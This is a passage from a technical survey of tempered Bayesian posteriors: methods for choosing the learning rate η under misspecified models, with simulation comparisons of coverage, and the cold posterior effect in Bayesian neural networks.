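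For generalized linear models, de Heide and colleagues prove that some positive η̄ exists under three assumptions. First, the parameters and inputs are limited so that the predicted means stay in a bounded range. Second, extreme outcomes are exponentially rare at every input. Third, some hypothesis gives the correct average outcome for every input, although it can be badly wrong about the noise around that average. With d parameters, the error then falls at a rate of about d log(n)/n, as it would if the model were correct. The second assumption is hard to avoid, because the condition can fail if extreme outcomes are much more common. De Heide and colleagues suspect that the third is stronger than necessary.

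They also looked for the failure under other priors. The Bayesian lasso, whose prior favours coefficients close to zero, had prevented the failure in the original design, but it failed when they replaced the covariates with sine and cosine waves. With 50 observations and 101 waves, it fitted the noise at η = 1 and did very well at η = 0.25. With 201 waves, the errors of the Bayesian lasso and the more modern horseshoe prior at first grew as data were added. A logistic regression with 25 irrelevant covariates also did much better at η = 0.125 than at η = 1, but de Heide and colleagues set that value by hand.

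The gains on real data are much smaller than the threefold difference in error in the original experiment. One test used daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport in 2011, with 300 days for training and 65 for testing. The mean squared error was 6.04 with SafeBayes, 6.16 with the ordinary Bayesian lasso and 6.53 with the horseshoe, in squared degrees Celsius. The typical error was therefore about 2.46 degrees with SafeBayes and 2.48 with the lasso. On hourly nitrogen dioxide levels in London, SafeBayes reduced the squared error by 5% compared with the lasso and by 2% compared with the horseshoe. De Heide and colleagues describe these as clear improvements. The improvements are small, but they do show that an η below 1 can help outside simulations.

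Sometimes the best η is above 1. In one example, the model allows probabilities of success between 0.2 and 0.8, but success never occurs. The best-fitting value is 0.2, and the data favour it more strongly than data from a source with a true probability of 0.2 would, so the analyst can safely learn faster than Bayes' rule allows. In a correctly specified logistic regression with a true coefficient of 4 and a prior centred on zero, η = 3 gave better predictions than η = 1. SafeBayes as described here can't find such values because its grid ends at 1.

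### Objections to the experiment

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the design to be difficult. Real data rarely have half of their points in exactly the same place. In the 2014 report, they conceded that a failure caused by wrongly assuming constant noise may not be very surprising in itself. They valued the example mainly for showing what can happen in principle and how to repair it.

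They also varied the design many times. The failure persisted on a smaller scale when the easy points had some noise. It also persisted when those points lay elsewhere and the true function was not zero. Changing the prior usually didn't help. One widely recommended prior worked with 50% easy points but failed dramatically when that share rose slightly. Fixing the noise variance well above the best-fitting value also prevented the failure, though an analyst would need some reason to choose such a value.

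Some of the advantage of SafeBayes is unrelated to the model being wrong. In the experiment with all 50 covariates, it had a lower squared error than Bayes' rule even when the model was correct. Coefficients drawn from the prior were typically much larger than the true ones, and a smaller η happened to compensate by shrinking the estimates. When the true coefficients were drawn from the prior, Bayes' rule was at least as good as any other method. SafeBayes then usually chose an η of 1/2 or 1/4 and did only slightly worse.

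Another objection is that Bayes' rule eventually recovers, as an existing theorem implies for any finite number of covariates. Grünwald and van Ommen reply that the delay is itself a serious problem and grows with the number of irrelevant covariates, whereas adding such covariates does no harm when the model is correct. They take this as a sign that Bayes' rule would never recover with infinitely many covariates.

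The simulations show a large error at realistic sample sizes, but the paper doesn't prove that the error can last forever, despite the word "inconsistency" in its title. It does show that a condition that would guarantee recovery fails when there are infinitely many covariates, but Bayes' rule could still recover without that condition. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved that permanent failure occurs in a related but more artificial classification problem.

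A statistician might instead fix the model by letting the noise vary with the inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that this is often the right response when the aim is to understand the data. They suggest using SafeBayes as a warning, because if an η far below 1 predicts better, something in the model is wrong. They defend tempering when a model is obviously false but contains a hypothesis that is good enough for the task. They accept that ordinary penalised regression is fine if the only task is to minimise squared error. An analyst who also wants a reliable estimate of that error has more reason to use SafeBayes.

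## Simulations that compare ways of choosing the learning rate

SafeBayes is designed to find a posterior that concentrates on good hypotheses, and in the running example it leaves coverage at 67%. Other methods are designed to improve the posterior's spread or its predictions. Most of these methods give similar results when the model is nearly right, so the informative simulations are those in which the model is badly wrong.

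### What the selectors try to match

Holmes and Walker match information. They measure how far one observation moves the analyst away from the prior, using the squared slope of the log-likelihood averaged over the prior. Tempering multiplies this gain by η². They choose η so that real data bring the same average gain as Bayes' rule would bring if the best-fitting hypothesis were true:

η² = (average gain if the best-fitting hypothesis were true)/(average gain from the actual data)

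Both gains on the right are calculated at η = 1. In the running example the slope is y − θ, so the average gain is the variance of y plus c, where c is the average squared distance between μ and values of θ drawn from the prior. The formula gives η = √[(1 + c)/(4 + c)], which lies between 0.5 and 1 and approaches 1 as the prior becomes vaguer, whereas correct coverage requires η = 0.25.

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker proposed a different match in *General Bayesian updating and the loss-likelihood bootstrap* (2019). They give the observations random weights, find the best fit to the weighted data, and repeat. In large samples the spread of these fits follows the sandwich formula. They then choose η so that the tempered posterior has the same total precision as the fits (the inverse of variance, summed over the parameters). This gives V/Λ for one parameter, or 0.25 in the running example, and for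 several parameters it gives the formula that produced η = 2.125 for the two means with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The mean with the smaller standard deviation dominates that result because the formula adds precisions.

In *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2019), Syring and Martin tune coverage itself. The analyst can't draw new data sets from the true source, so they draw, say, 500 resamples from the data they have, with replacement. For each resample they compute the tempered posterior and its 95% region, and they count how many regions contain θ̂, the estimate from the original data. Then they adjust η and start again:

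new η = old η + k × (estimated coverage − 0.95)

In the running example, estimated coverage at η = 1 would be about 67%, so a first step with k = 1 lowers η to 0.72. The step size k shrinks each round, slowly enough that η can move any distance but fast enough that the bootstrap's random errors average out. η settles near 0.25. An analyst who also wants 90% intervals has to repeat the process and may end up with a different posterior.

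### Wu and Martin's comparison

Wu and Martin ran these three selectors and SafeBayes on the same simulated data. Their simplest test was the normal model with the wrong variance. All four did well when the assumed variance was nearly right. As the assumed variance became less accurate, coverage fell steadily for SafeBayes and for Holmes and Walker's method, while the other two stayed at 95%.

The next test was a linear regression with four coefficients. The analyst assumes constant noise, but the true noise depends on the first covariate. Its standard deviation is 1 in every version for the 5% of observations with the highest values of that covariate. For the middle 90% and the lowest 5%, it is 0.5 and 0.25 in the mild version, 0.25 and 0.05 in the moderate version, and 0.1 and 0.01 in the severe version. The table gives the coverage of 95% regions for all four coefficients together over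 1,000 data sets, with the average η in brackets.

| Noise pattern, sample size | Syring and Martin | SafeBayes | Holmes and Walker | Lyddon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, 100 | 95% (0.95) | 94% (0.92) | 93% (1.00) | 89% (1.18) |
| Mild, 400 | 95% (0.94) | 94% (0.93) | 94% (0.99) | 94% (0.99) |
| Moderate, 100 | 95% (0.79) | 90% (0.90) | 89% (0.98) | 76% (1.33) |
| Moderate, 400 | 94% (0.74) | 89% (0.93) | 88% (0.96) | 88% (0.97) |
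| Severe, 100 | 98% (0.54) | 87% (0.75) | 80% (0.94) | 38% (2.45) |
| Severe, 400 | 95% (0.53) | 84% (0.78) | 81% (0.89) | 69% (1.25) |

Only bootstrap calibration kept its coverage. Lyddon and colleagues' method, which had been faultless with one parameter, did worse than Bayes' rule would have, because it raised η when it should have lowered it. This is probably because the formula inverts an estimate of Λ, so an estimate that is too small in some direction makes η too large. With 100 observations, only five come from the noisy group that causes most of the error.

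The choice of η made no visible difference to the estimates. In the severe version with 100 observations, the mean squared error was 0.07 for every selector, although η ranged from 0.54 to 2.45. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, by contrast, a smaller η could shrink dozens of unneeded coefficients.

With heavy-tailed errors (Student t with five, four or three degrees of freedom), three of the selectors had coverage between 94% and 97% in every setting. Their η was mostly between 0.86 and 1, so Bayes' rule needed little adjustment. Lyddon and colleagues' method was again the exception, with coverage of 81% in the worst case. Skewed errors, and uneven noise unrelated to the covariates, caused so few problems for any selector that Wu and Martin left out the tables for those cases.

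A later paper, *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, partly corrects the method in *General Bayesian updating*. It replaces the formula for the learning rate with the sum of the diagonal entries of V divided by the sum of those of Λ, which avoids the inversion, and proves that the new rate is never larger than the old one. In the example with two means, the rate falls from 2.125 to 0.47, which raises coverage of the noisier mean from about 50% to 85%. In a regression modelled on Wu and Martin's, with 100 observations, the new formula raised coverage from 45% to 92%.

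### When no learning rate helps

Wu and Martin's last example comes from medical statistics. Doctors measure each patient's improvement, such as the fall in blood pressure, and the patient reports whether the treatment worked. The analyst wants the threshold of improvement that best separates patients who report success from the rest. In a logistic regression, this threshold is where the fitted probability of success crosses 1/2.

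The true probability followed a different curve, the distribution function of a mixture of two normal distributions. When their means are far apart, the curve rises steeply, levels off near 0.7 and then rises again. A logistic curve can't have a plateau, so it crosses 1/2 in the wrong place.

In the most severe version, bootstrap calibration's coverage fell from 74% with 100 observations to 53% with 200 and 24% with 400, as the interval narrowed around the wrong threshold. The other selectors' coverage was within about five percentage points of these figures. At 400 observations, the typical error of the estimate was about 0.5, but the calibrated interval extended only 0.35 to either side.

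Bootstrap calibration can't detect this error because it checks whether the regions contain θ̂, which has the same bias as the regions. It would have estimated coverage at close to 95%, when the true coverage was 24%. Wu and Martin could see the difference only because they had chosen the true curve. An analyst working with real patient data would have had only the estimate, with no way to check it against the true coverage.

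To rescue the example, they dropped the logistic curve and gave each candidate threshold θ a loss of 1 for every patient it puts on the wrong side and 0 for the others. The posterior is then proportional to

prior × exp(−η × number of patients on the wrong side of θ)

The analyst's target is defined as the threshold that minimises the expected loss, so the posterior is centred in the right place and η only has to set its width. Bootstrap calibration then gave between 93% and 97% coverage in all nine combinations of severity and sample size, including 96% where it had previously given 24%.

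Changing the loss alone was not enough. SafeBayes kept η near 1 with the same loss, and its coverage fell to about 60% at 400 observations. The methods of Holmes and Walker and of Lyddon and colleagues need derivatives, which this loss doesn't have. In the severe case at 400 observations, the new posterior's calibrated intervals were almost three times as long as the logistic ones. In the mild case, where the logistic model was nearly right, the squared error of its estimate was about twice that of the logistic estimate.

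### Calibrating one chosen quantity

Bootstrap calibration was the most reliable method in these tests, but it is slow, and as of 2020 nobody had proved that it achieves its target coverage. In a Poisson regression on the publications of 915 biochemists, it took 26 minutes, while the formulas based on V and Λ took under two seconds. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) speeds up the bootstrap by giving the observations continuous random weights instead of resampling them.

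Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, avoids the bootstrap altogether. The analyst first picks one quantity of interest, such as a single coefficient, and computes a trial posterior. If an observation counted slightly more, the posterior mean of that quantity would change at a rate of

−η × (posterior covariance between the quantity and the observation's loss)

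From these rates, the analyst can predict how much the posterior mean would vary across resampled datasets without having to resample. The analyst then multiplies η by the ratio of the posterior variance to this predicted variance. In the running example with a flat prior, the posterior variance is 1/(100η) and the predicted variance is about 0.04 for any trial η, so one step takes η to 0.25 from any starting point.

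Tanaka tested the method on a regression with uneven noise and 800 observations. The method gave 96% coverage for the chosen quantity, compared with 95% for bootstrap calibration, 80% for the formula that sums Λ, 68% for Lyddon and colleagues' formula and 26% for SafeBayes. Even with constant noise, SafeBayes reached only 53%. In median regression, the coverage of Tanaka's method was too low in small samples, at 90% with 100 observations.

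It needs two posterior computations, while bootstrap calibration typically needed between 1,000 and 10,000. In one design with 800 observations, however, the bootstrap still finished sooner. The resulting η suits only the chosen quantity. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) illustrates this with a model of two related counts. When η rose above its calibrated value, coverage generally fell faster for the parameter that links the counts than for the others.

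### Learning η from held-out data

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, hold out part of the data to learn η, because the analyst can't put a prior on η and learn it from the same data as θ. They compute the tempered posterior from the training part and treat the probability it gives to the held-out part as a likelihood for η. Combining this likelihood with a prior on η gives a posterior over learning rates.

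There are two ways to score the held-out data. The pooled score is the joint probability of all the held-out observations, averaged once over θ. It favours an η whose posterior puts high density on the best-fitting parameter. The product score multiplies the predictive probabilities of the individual observations, each computed separately, so it favours an η that predicts single observations well.

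In the running example, suppose ȳ misses μ by d. With unlimited held-out data, the best pooled η is 1/(100d²). This is 0.25 if d equals its standard deviation of 0.2, but 1 if d is 0.1 and 25 if d is 0.02. The pooled score therefore fits η to the error in one training set's mean, whereas coverage is measured across all possible training sets. Lee and colleagues prove that the pooled posterior for η stays spread out however much held-out data there is. The product posterior usually narrows, but in this example it narrows to about 1/300, close to the value cross-validation tends to find.

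After choosing η, they apply it to the training and held-out data combined. That worked in their experiments, but it would fail in this example, where an η of 1/304 gives the right predictive variance of 4 with 100 observations but only 2.5 with 200.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues simulated a time series in which the analyst assumed equal measurement noise in two parts of the data, and they tempered only the suspect part. When the noise levels differed, the chosen η generally predicted new data better than either using that part fully or leaving it out. When the levels were equal, Bayes' rule did better. As in every simulation in this section, all the held-out and test data for the trusted part came from the same source as its training data. If an analyst tunes η to 0.25 on data with variance 4 and then uses it on new data with variance 9, coverage falls from 95% to 81%, and the tuning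 procedure gives no warning.

Most of these simulations involve only a few parameters. Lee and colleagues also tried a much larger model, with over 5,500 parameters in one case, which sorts uses of words such as "bank" and "mouse" by meaning in English texts from 1810 to 2010. Nobody knows this model's best-fitting parameters, so they couldn't measure coverage and instead used Brier scores, which compare the model's probabilities with the true meanings (0 is perfect and 2 is worst). On all ten data sets, some η below 1 beat Bayes' rule, but the procedure didn't always choose such a value. For "bug", it chose η = 0.3, which scored 0.330, while Bayes' rule scored 0.300 and η = 0.4 scored 0.265.

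### Learning rates that vanish or become infinite

Most theorems about tempering assume a fixed η. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) studied how an η chosen from the data behaves as the sample grows. They simulated a regression with two covariates and known noise variance. In the version where the model was wrong, it omitted a third covariate that also affected the outcome. They generated up to 1,000 data sets at each of three sample sizes, the largest being 5,000.

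| How the analyst chooses η | Correct model | Covariate left out |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | settles at a constant | settles at a constant |
| Leave-one-out, squared error | settles at a constant | settles at a constant |
| Leave-one-out, log score of the forecast | infinite in about half of data sets, otherwise falls as n^(−0.63) | falls as n^(−1.04) |
| One training and test split, squared error | infinite in about half of data sets, otherwise falls as n^(−0.63) | infinite in about half of data sets, otherwise falls as n^(−0.61) |

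The rate is near 1/n for the same reason that it was 1/304 in the running example, and here the extra noise comes from the missing covariate. The jumps to infinity are the instability that McLatchie and colleagues found in cross-validation. One analyst could therefore report no uncertainty while another, with data from the same source, reports far too much.

Ray and colleagues prove that the posterior's behavior changes at two thresholds for how fast η falls as n grows. If η falls more slowly than 1/n, the effective sample size nη still grows, and the posterior becomes normal around θ̂, as it does with a fixed η. If η falls at the rate 1/n, the normal limit fails. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the prior is uniform, and η = 10/n. As the number of tosses grows, the posterior approaches a beta distribution with parameters 7 and 5, which is the ordinary posterior after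 six heads and four tails.

The higher threshold, 1/√n, concerns the posterior mean. The prior pulls it away from θ̂ by an amount of order 1/(nη), while θ̂ itself has a sampling error of order 1/√n. The pull is negligible by comparison only if η falls more slowly than 1/√n. Take the running example with 10,000 observations, μ = 1 and a standard normal prior, so that θ̂ has a standard deviation of 0.02:

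| η | Pull of the prior on the posterior mean | In standard deviations of θ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/4) = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| n^(−1/2) = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| n^(−3/4) = 0.001 | 0.09 | 4.5 |

In the last row the posterior is still wide enough to include μ easily, but its mean is a much worse estimate than ȳ. The exponents of −0.63 and −0.61 lie between the thresholds. An analyst who tunes η in these ways gets a normal posterior, but its mean is less accurate, at least in the data sets where η is finite.

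The proofs assume a fixed number of parameters and an η that closely follows a non-random sequence. A separate result covers the mixture of finite and infinite values. Real data can also behave differently from the simulation. When Ray and colleagues drew subsamples from the 1988 wages of 28,155 American men, leave-one-out with the log score always chose an effectively infinite η, and no method produced the 1/n rate.

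### A predictive check that cannot identify η

Zafar and Nicholls had chosen the learning rate for their word-meaning model in another way in 2024. For each η, they drew parameter values from the tempered posterior and simulated a data set from each. They computed the fraction of simulated data sets that had a lower log-likelihood, under the values that generated them, than the real data had under the posterior mean. A fraction near zero suggests that the model fits badly. They chose the smallest η for which this fraction was at least 0.10.

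Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that this procedure can't work for linear regression with normal noise and a flat prior. If the noise variance is known, changing η doesn't move the posterior mean, so the log-likelihood of the real data stays the same. The simulated data also scatter equally around the values that generated them, whichever values the analyst drew, so the fraction is the same for every η.

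In the running example, the fraction is practically zero at every η, so the procedure rejects every value, including the correct one, 0.25. If the true variance were 0.25 instead of 4, the fraction would be practically 1 at every η, and the procedure would choose the smallest η available, although correct coverage requires η = 4.

With an unknown variance and the standard uninformative prior, the fraction does change with η, but it depends only on η, the sample size and the number of coefficients. The analyst could therefore work out the chosen η before collecting any data. It is usually the smallest value on the grid. Le simulated 80 observations and three coefficients, and the procedure chose η = 0.1, which treats the sample as eight observations. The resulting 90% predictive intervals contained between 97% and 99% of new outcomes. They were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as the intervals from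 η = 1 or from an η chosen on held-out data, both of which had close to 90% coverage. This happened whether the data were normal, heavy-tailed or contaminated with outliers.

An informative prior makes the fraction depend on the data again, but Le attributes this to conflict between the prior and the data, not to an ability to detect a wrong model. The proof doesn't cover the word-meaning model, which isn't a linear regression. For models close to a linear regression, Le suggests computing the fraction for every η before fitting anything. If the fraction never falls below 0.10, the analyst should use held-out data or bootstrap calibration instead.

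## Experiments that found cold posteriors in neural networks

Work on wrong models mostly favours learning rates below 1, but experiments on neural networks favoured rates above 1. Wenzel and colleagues found that predictions on held-out data are best at a posterior temperature T below 1. They named this finding "cold posteriors", and it is also called the cold posterior effect. It is still partly open whether the effect is general to neural networks or results from how people train and sample them.

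### Drawing networks from a posterior

A neural network uses adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them, to turn an input, such as a photograph, into a probability for each possible label. θ is the full list of weights, so each value of θ is one hypothesis. Under the usual prior, the weights are independent normal variables centred on zero. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the network gives to the true labels. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to search for one good setting of the weights, repeatedly adjusting them to fit a small random batch of examples. A Bayesian prediction averages the forecasts of many settings drawn from the posterior.

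We can't compute this posterior exactly, because rescaling it to sum to one would mean adding up prior times likelihood over every setting of the weights. With only ten values for each of a million weights, there are 10^1,000,000 settings. Samplers can work without the rescaling constant because they use only the ratio of the posterior at two settings, where the constant cancels, and the slope of the log posterior, which the constant doesn't affect.

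Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) works like a ball sliding over a landscape whose height is

U(θ) = −log[prior × likelihood]

Plausible weights lie in the valleys. The sampler gives the ball a random push and follows its path in many small steps, using the slope of U at each one. The end of the path is the candidate for the next draw. An exact path would conserve the ball's energy, so any increase in energy is numerical error, and the sampler accepts the candidate with probability exp(−increase). This correction ensures that the draws come from the right distribution in the long run. The full-batch version is very slow because every step uses the whole data set.

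Stochastic-gradient samplers estimate the slope from a small batch and leave out the accept-or-reject step. In its simplest form, one step is

new momentum = (1 − hγ) × momentum − h × (estimated slope of U) + √(2hγT) × random noise

new weights = weights + h × new momentum

where h is the step size and γ the friction. The temperature appears only in the noise term. At T = 0 the noise disappears and the procedure is ordinary training by SGD with momentum. At T = 1 it samples roughly from the Bayesian posterior. The approximation has two sources of error, the randomness of the batches and the finite size of the steps.

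### Three scores that can disagree

These experiments measure predictive performance in several ways. Accuracy is the share of test examples for which the most probable label is correct. Log loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of −log(probability given to the true label), so lower is better. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

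If half of a set of film reviews are positive, a model that always gives 50% to each label has no calibration error but is only 50% accurate. Another model gives 51% to the correct label every time. Its accuracy is 100%, its calibration error is 49 percentage points, and its log loss is 0.67, barely below the first model's 0.69.

### What Wenzel and colleagues found

The experiments used two networks. ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, classified CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, with 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. A small text network classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 20,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. Every weight had a normal prior with variance 1. For the images, a stochastic-gradient sampler went through the training data 1,500 times, and the prediction was the average over 27 networks saved along the way.

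On the images, the average of these networks at T = 1 had 88.2% accuracy and a log loss of 0.358. A single network from ordinary training reached 92.22% accuracy, about 400 fewer mistakes on the test set. Below T = 1/10, the Bayesian average improved clearly on both scores, and it still beat the single network at T = 0.0001. On the reviews, accuracy at T = 1 was 82% and log loss was 0.425, again worse than ordinary training. The best temperatures there were between about 0.01 and 0.2. The paper reports the baseline's best test result from any pass through the review data, which gave the baseline an advantage because it overfitted. Lowering the temperature also reduced the calibration error on both tasks.

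This result was surprising after the work on wrong models. At T = 0.0001, each photograph counts as if it appeared ten thousand times in the data. If the prior and the likelihood are right and the sampling is exact, T = 1 gives the best predictions on average, so the gain from cooling means that at least one of these conditions fails.

Earlier researchers had cooled their posteriors with little comment, sometimes by accident. One paper used T = 1/√n because of a programming mistake. With 50,000 examples, this is equivalent to counting each example about 224 times. Another paper's original code also cooled the posterior unintentionally. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

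### Was the sampler at fault?

An inaccurate sampler was the most obvious possible explanation for the cold posteriors, so Wenzel and colleagues checked theirs in several ways. One check used the momentum, which follows a known distribution in an accurate simulation, so its average square should fall within a certain range 99% of the time. It did so 98.9% of the time for the image network and 95.4% for the text network. Without two refinements to the sampler, these figures fell to 68% and 38%.

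They also compared the sampler with full-batch HMC on tiny networks of one to three layers with ten units each. A random network had generated the 100 training points, so T = 1 had to be best on average. It was with both samplers, and their results agreed closely. The test rules out a built-in bias toward cold posteriors, but results from such small networks are weak evidence about ResNet-20.

The number of draws did not explain the poor result at T = 1 either. Extrapolating from the 27 image networks to infinitely many reduced the log loss at T = 1 only to about 0.341, still worse than at lower temperatures. The best T stayed below 1 for every batch size and prior variance tested. In simpler networks trained on the same photographs, the best T fell as the networks became deeper or wider.

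The cold posterior effect nearly disappeared when Wenzel and colleagues removed data augmentation and batch normalisation from the image network. Data augmentation randomly flips and shifts the photographs during training, and batch normalisation makes the output for one photograph depend on the others in its batch. Neither fits the assumption that the likelihood is a product with one factor per photograph. Without them, lowering T from 1 to 0.019 raised accuracy only from 87.1% to 87.8% and left the log loss almost unchanged, at 0.392 and 0.393. Wenzel and colleagues called this test slightly inconclusive and pointed out that their text network had used neither technique.

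### Full-batch sampling at great expense

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) removed the mini-batch approximation by running full-batch HMC on 512 specialised chips, with nearly the same two networks. For CIFAR-10 they used 40,960 photographs without augmentation and replaced batch normalisation with a method that treats each photograph separately. A single draw took 70,248 steps and about an hour. The 720 draws they kept, together with the warm-up, took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data, while a normal training run in the same study took 500.

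They could not prove that the sampler had explored the whole posterior, but they looked for evidence by comparing the variation between separate runs with the variation within each run. The two nearly matched for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. Some individual weights still differed greatly between runs, but different weights can produce the same predictions.

At T = 1, HMC reached 89.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks and 83.4% for a single network. HMC also had the best log loss on CIFAR-10, on the harder CIFAR-100 and on IMDB. So Bayes' rule without cooling could beat ordinary training, at least when neither used augmentation. But the single network in the 2020 experiments had reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10 with augmentation and slightly more data, a higher accuracy than either set of Bayesian results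 at T = 1.

The single network was very overconfident, HMC was somewhat underconfident, and the ensemble of trained networks was better calibrated than HMC. HMC was underconfident because it averages over networks that can disagree. For some photographs, one draw gave the true label a probability near 1 and the next gave it a probability near 0, so the average was intermediate even though each network was confident. Cooling sharpens the posterior, which makes the sampled networks more alike and their average more confident. This may be why cooling can reduce calibration error.

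Izmailov and colleagues varied the temperature of full-batch HMC from 0.03 to 10 on the film reviews. T = 1 had the best accuracy and log loss, while colder posteriors had a slightly lower calibration error. They ran each temperature only once, with 40 draws, and did not repeat the sweep on CIFAR-10, where the cold posterior effect had been clearest.

### The role of data augmentation

The CIFAR-10 experiments used the 2020 code, with augmentation and batch normalisation switched on and off separately. The results at each temperature come from a single run of the stochastic-gradient sampler.

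| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, batch normalisation | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Augmentation, separate normalisation | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| No augmentation, batch normalisation | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| No augmentation, separate normalisation | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

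Cooling raised accuracy by about four points with augmentation, but without augmentation it worsened both scores, whichever normalisation they used. They concluded that the cold posterior effect is largely an artefact of augmentation. Their intuition was that a flipped or shifted photograph adds some information that the likelihood doesn't count, so a lower temperature may be a reasonable way to count it.

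The table is strong evidence about CIFAR-10, though its last row doesn't quite match the 2020 test without augmentation, where cooling to an even lower temperature slightly raised accuracy. Augmentation also can't explain the film-review result, because that experiment used none. The disagreement over film reviews seems to come from the sampler's settings. With the published code's default settings, Izmailov and colleagues got 85.5% accuracy and a log loss of 0.35 at T = 1, much better than the original paper's 82% and 0.425. They also argued that batch noise and finite steps make a stochastic-gradient sampler spread its draws too widely. If so, a run set to T = 1 effectively samples at a slightly higher temperature, and lowering T partly corrects for this.

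### Corrupted inputs

The same study reported a result much less favourable to Bayes' rule on CIFAR-10-C, which consists of the CIFAR-10 test photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities. The networks had trained only on clean photographs.

| Method, all at T = 1 where it applies | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
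| Single trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 trained networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Simplest stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Sampler from the 2020 experiments | 87.5% | 73.4% |

On corrupted photographs, HMC's accuracy fell by almost 19 points, to the level of a single network that had been six points worse on clean photographs. Its log loss was also poor for most corruptions, while its calibration error was mixed. The simplest sampler was the most robust. Another stochastic-gradient sampler, whose predictions were closest to HMC's, reached only 76.4% accuracy on the corrupted photographs. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that doing well on corrupted data may be a sign that an approximate Bayesian method approximates the posterior badly.

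Cooling did help with noisy test images. The researchers trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and added random noise to the test images. At one high noise level, an ordinarily trained network still classified about 60% correctly, while a single HMC draw at T = 1 classified only about 20% correctly. At T = 0.001, HMC was about as robust as ordinary training. They suggest that each draw at T = 1 fits the data less well than a trained network does. Averaging the draws makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones.

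Part of the benefit may come from tempering the prior rather than giving the data more weight. In MNIST, some pixels at the edge are black in every training image, so the data contain no information about the weights attached to them. At T = 1 these weights keep their prior distribution, and when noise brightens such a pixel, each sampled network multiplies its value by a random number. At T = 0.001 the standard deviation of such a weight is about 1/32 of its prior value. Raising the learning rate η would leave the weight's distribution unchanged, because η does not act on the prior. However, a narrower prior probably explains only part of the benefit, since Izmailov and colleagues also varied the prior's width at T = 1 and could not close the gap.

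They expected cooling to make HMC more robust on CIFAR-10-C too, but did not test this. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) later compared an improved stochastic-gradient sampler with a standard one at several temperatures, on CIFAR-10-C and other altered versions of CIFAR-10. The improved sampler did better on every data set at every temperature, so better sampling helps whether or not the posterior is cold. But stochastic-gradient samplers were already more robust than full-batch HMC in 2021, so this is only indirect evidence of how cooling would affect full-batch HMC.

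### Better samplers since 2025

Recent work has focused on making sampling faster. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) starts many short runs from trained networks and uses a method related to HMC in which the ball's energy stays fixed. This approach was up to ten times faster than methods based on the No-U-Turn Sampler, a widely used self-tuning form of HMC, and predicted at least as well. It still needed the whole data set at every step.

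*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) adapted this sampler to small batches. On CIFAR-10, with an 11-million-weight network, the sampler had 91.4% accuracy and a log loss of 0.260, compared with 90.0% and 0.303 for an ensemble of trained networks. With a 22-million-weight vision transformer on another image set, its accuracy was nearly the same as the ensemble's (77.3% against 76.9%), but its log loss was lower (0.771 against 0.986). An older stochastic-gradient sampler did about equally well on CIFAR-10.

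These runs targeted the ordinary posterior, at T = 1. They show that Bayesian averaging can compete at that temperature in networks much larger than ResNet-20. Sommer and colleagues compared samplers, not temperatures, so the runs do not show that T = 1 is best. They also found that mini-batch noise biases a sampler when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. In a ten-dimensional test with a known answer, correcting for this reduced the squared bias from 0.50 to 0.055, compared with 0.0001 for the full-batch version. Even a good mini-batch sampler at T = 1 therefore draws from a distribution slightly different from the Bayesian posterior.

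*The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) lists the cold posterior effect among the misconceptions that hold sampling back. It attributes much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood for classification, not to a flaw in the posterior itself. The paper argues for wider use of sampling, and most of the results it collects are favourable. In a network of 73 million weights, sampling gave a log loss of 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and a calibration error of 0.005, compared with 0.56 and 0.014 for averaging the weights from one training run. The largest example sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights of the language model Llama 3. Sampling made the model better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but its loss on English text rose from 4.20 to 4.40. None of these comparisons varies the temperature.

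Bayesian neural networks do not always need cooling to predict well. For image classification with augmentation, cooling has improved accuracy, log loss and calibration error together, and no later sampling result here contradicts that. Without augmentation, T = 1 looks close to optimal for accuracy and log loss, but the evidence is one small HMC sweep on film reviews and a few runs on CIFAR-10. The newest broad sweep, by Cheng and colleagues, also left out augmentation, but it used approximations that take less compute than sampling, and the size of the cooling effect varied with the approximation.

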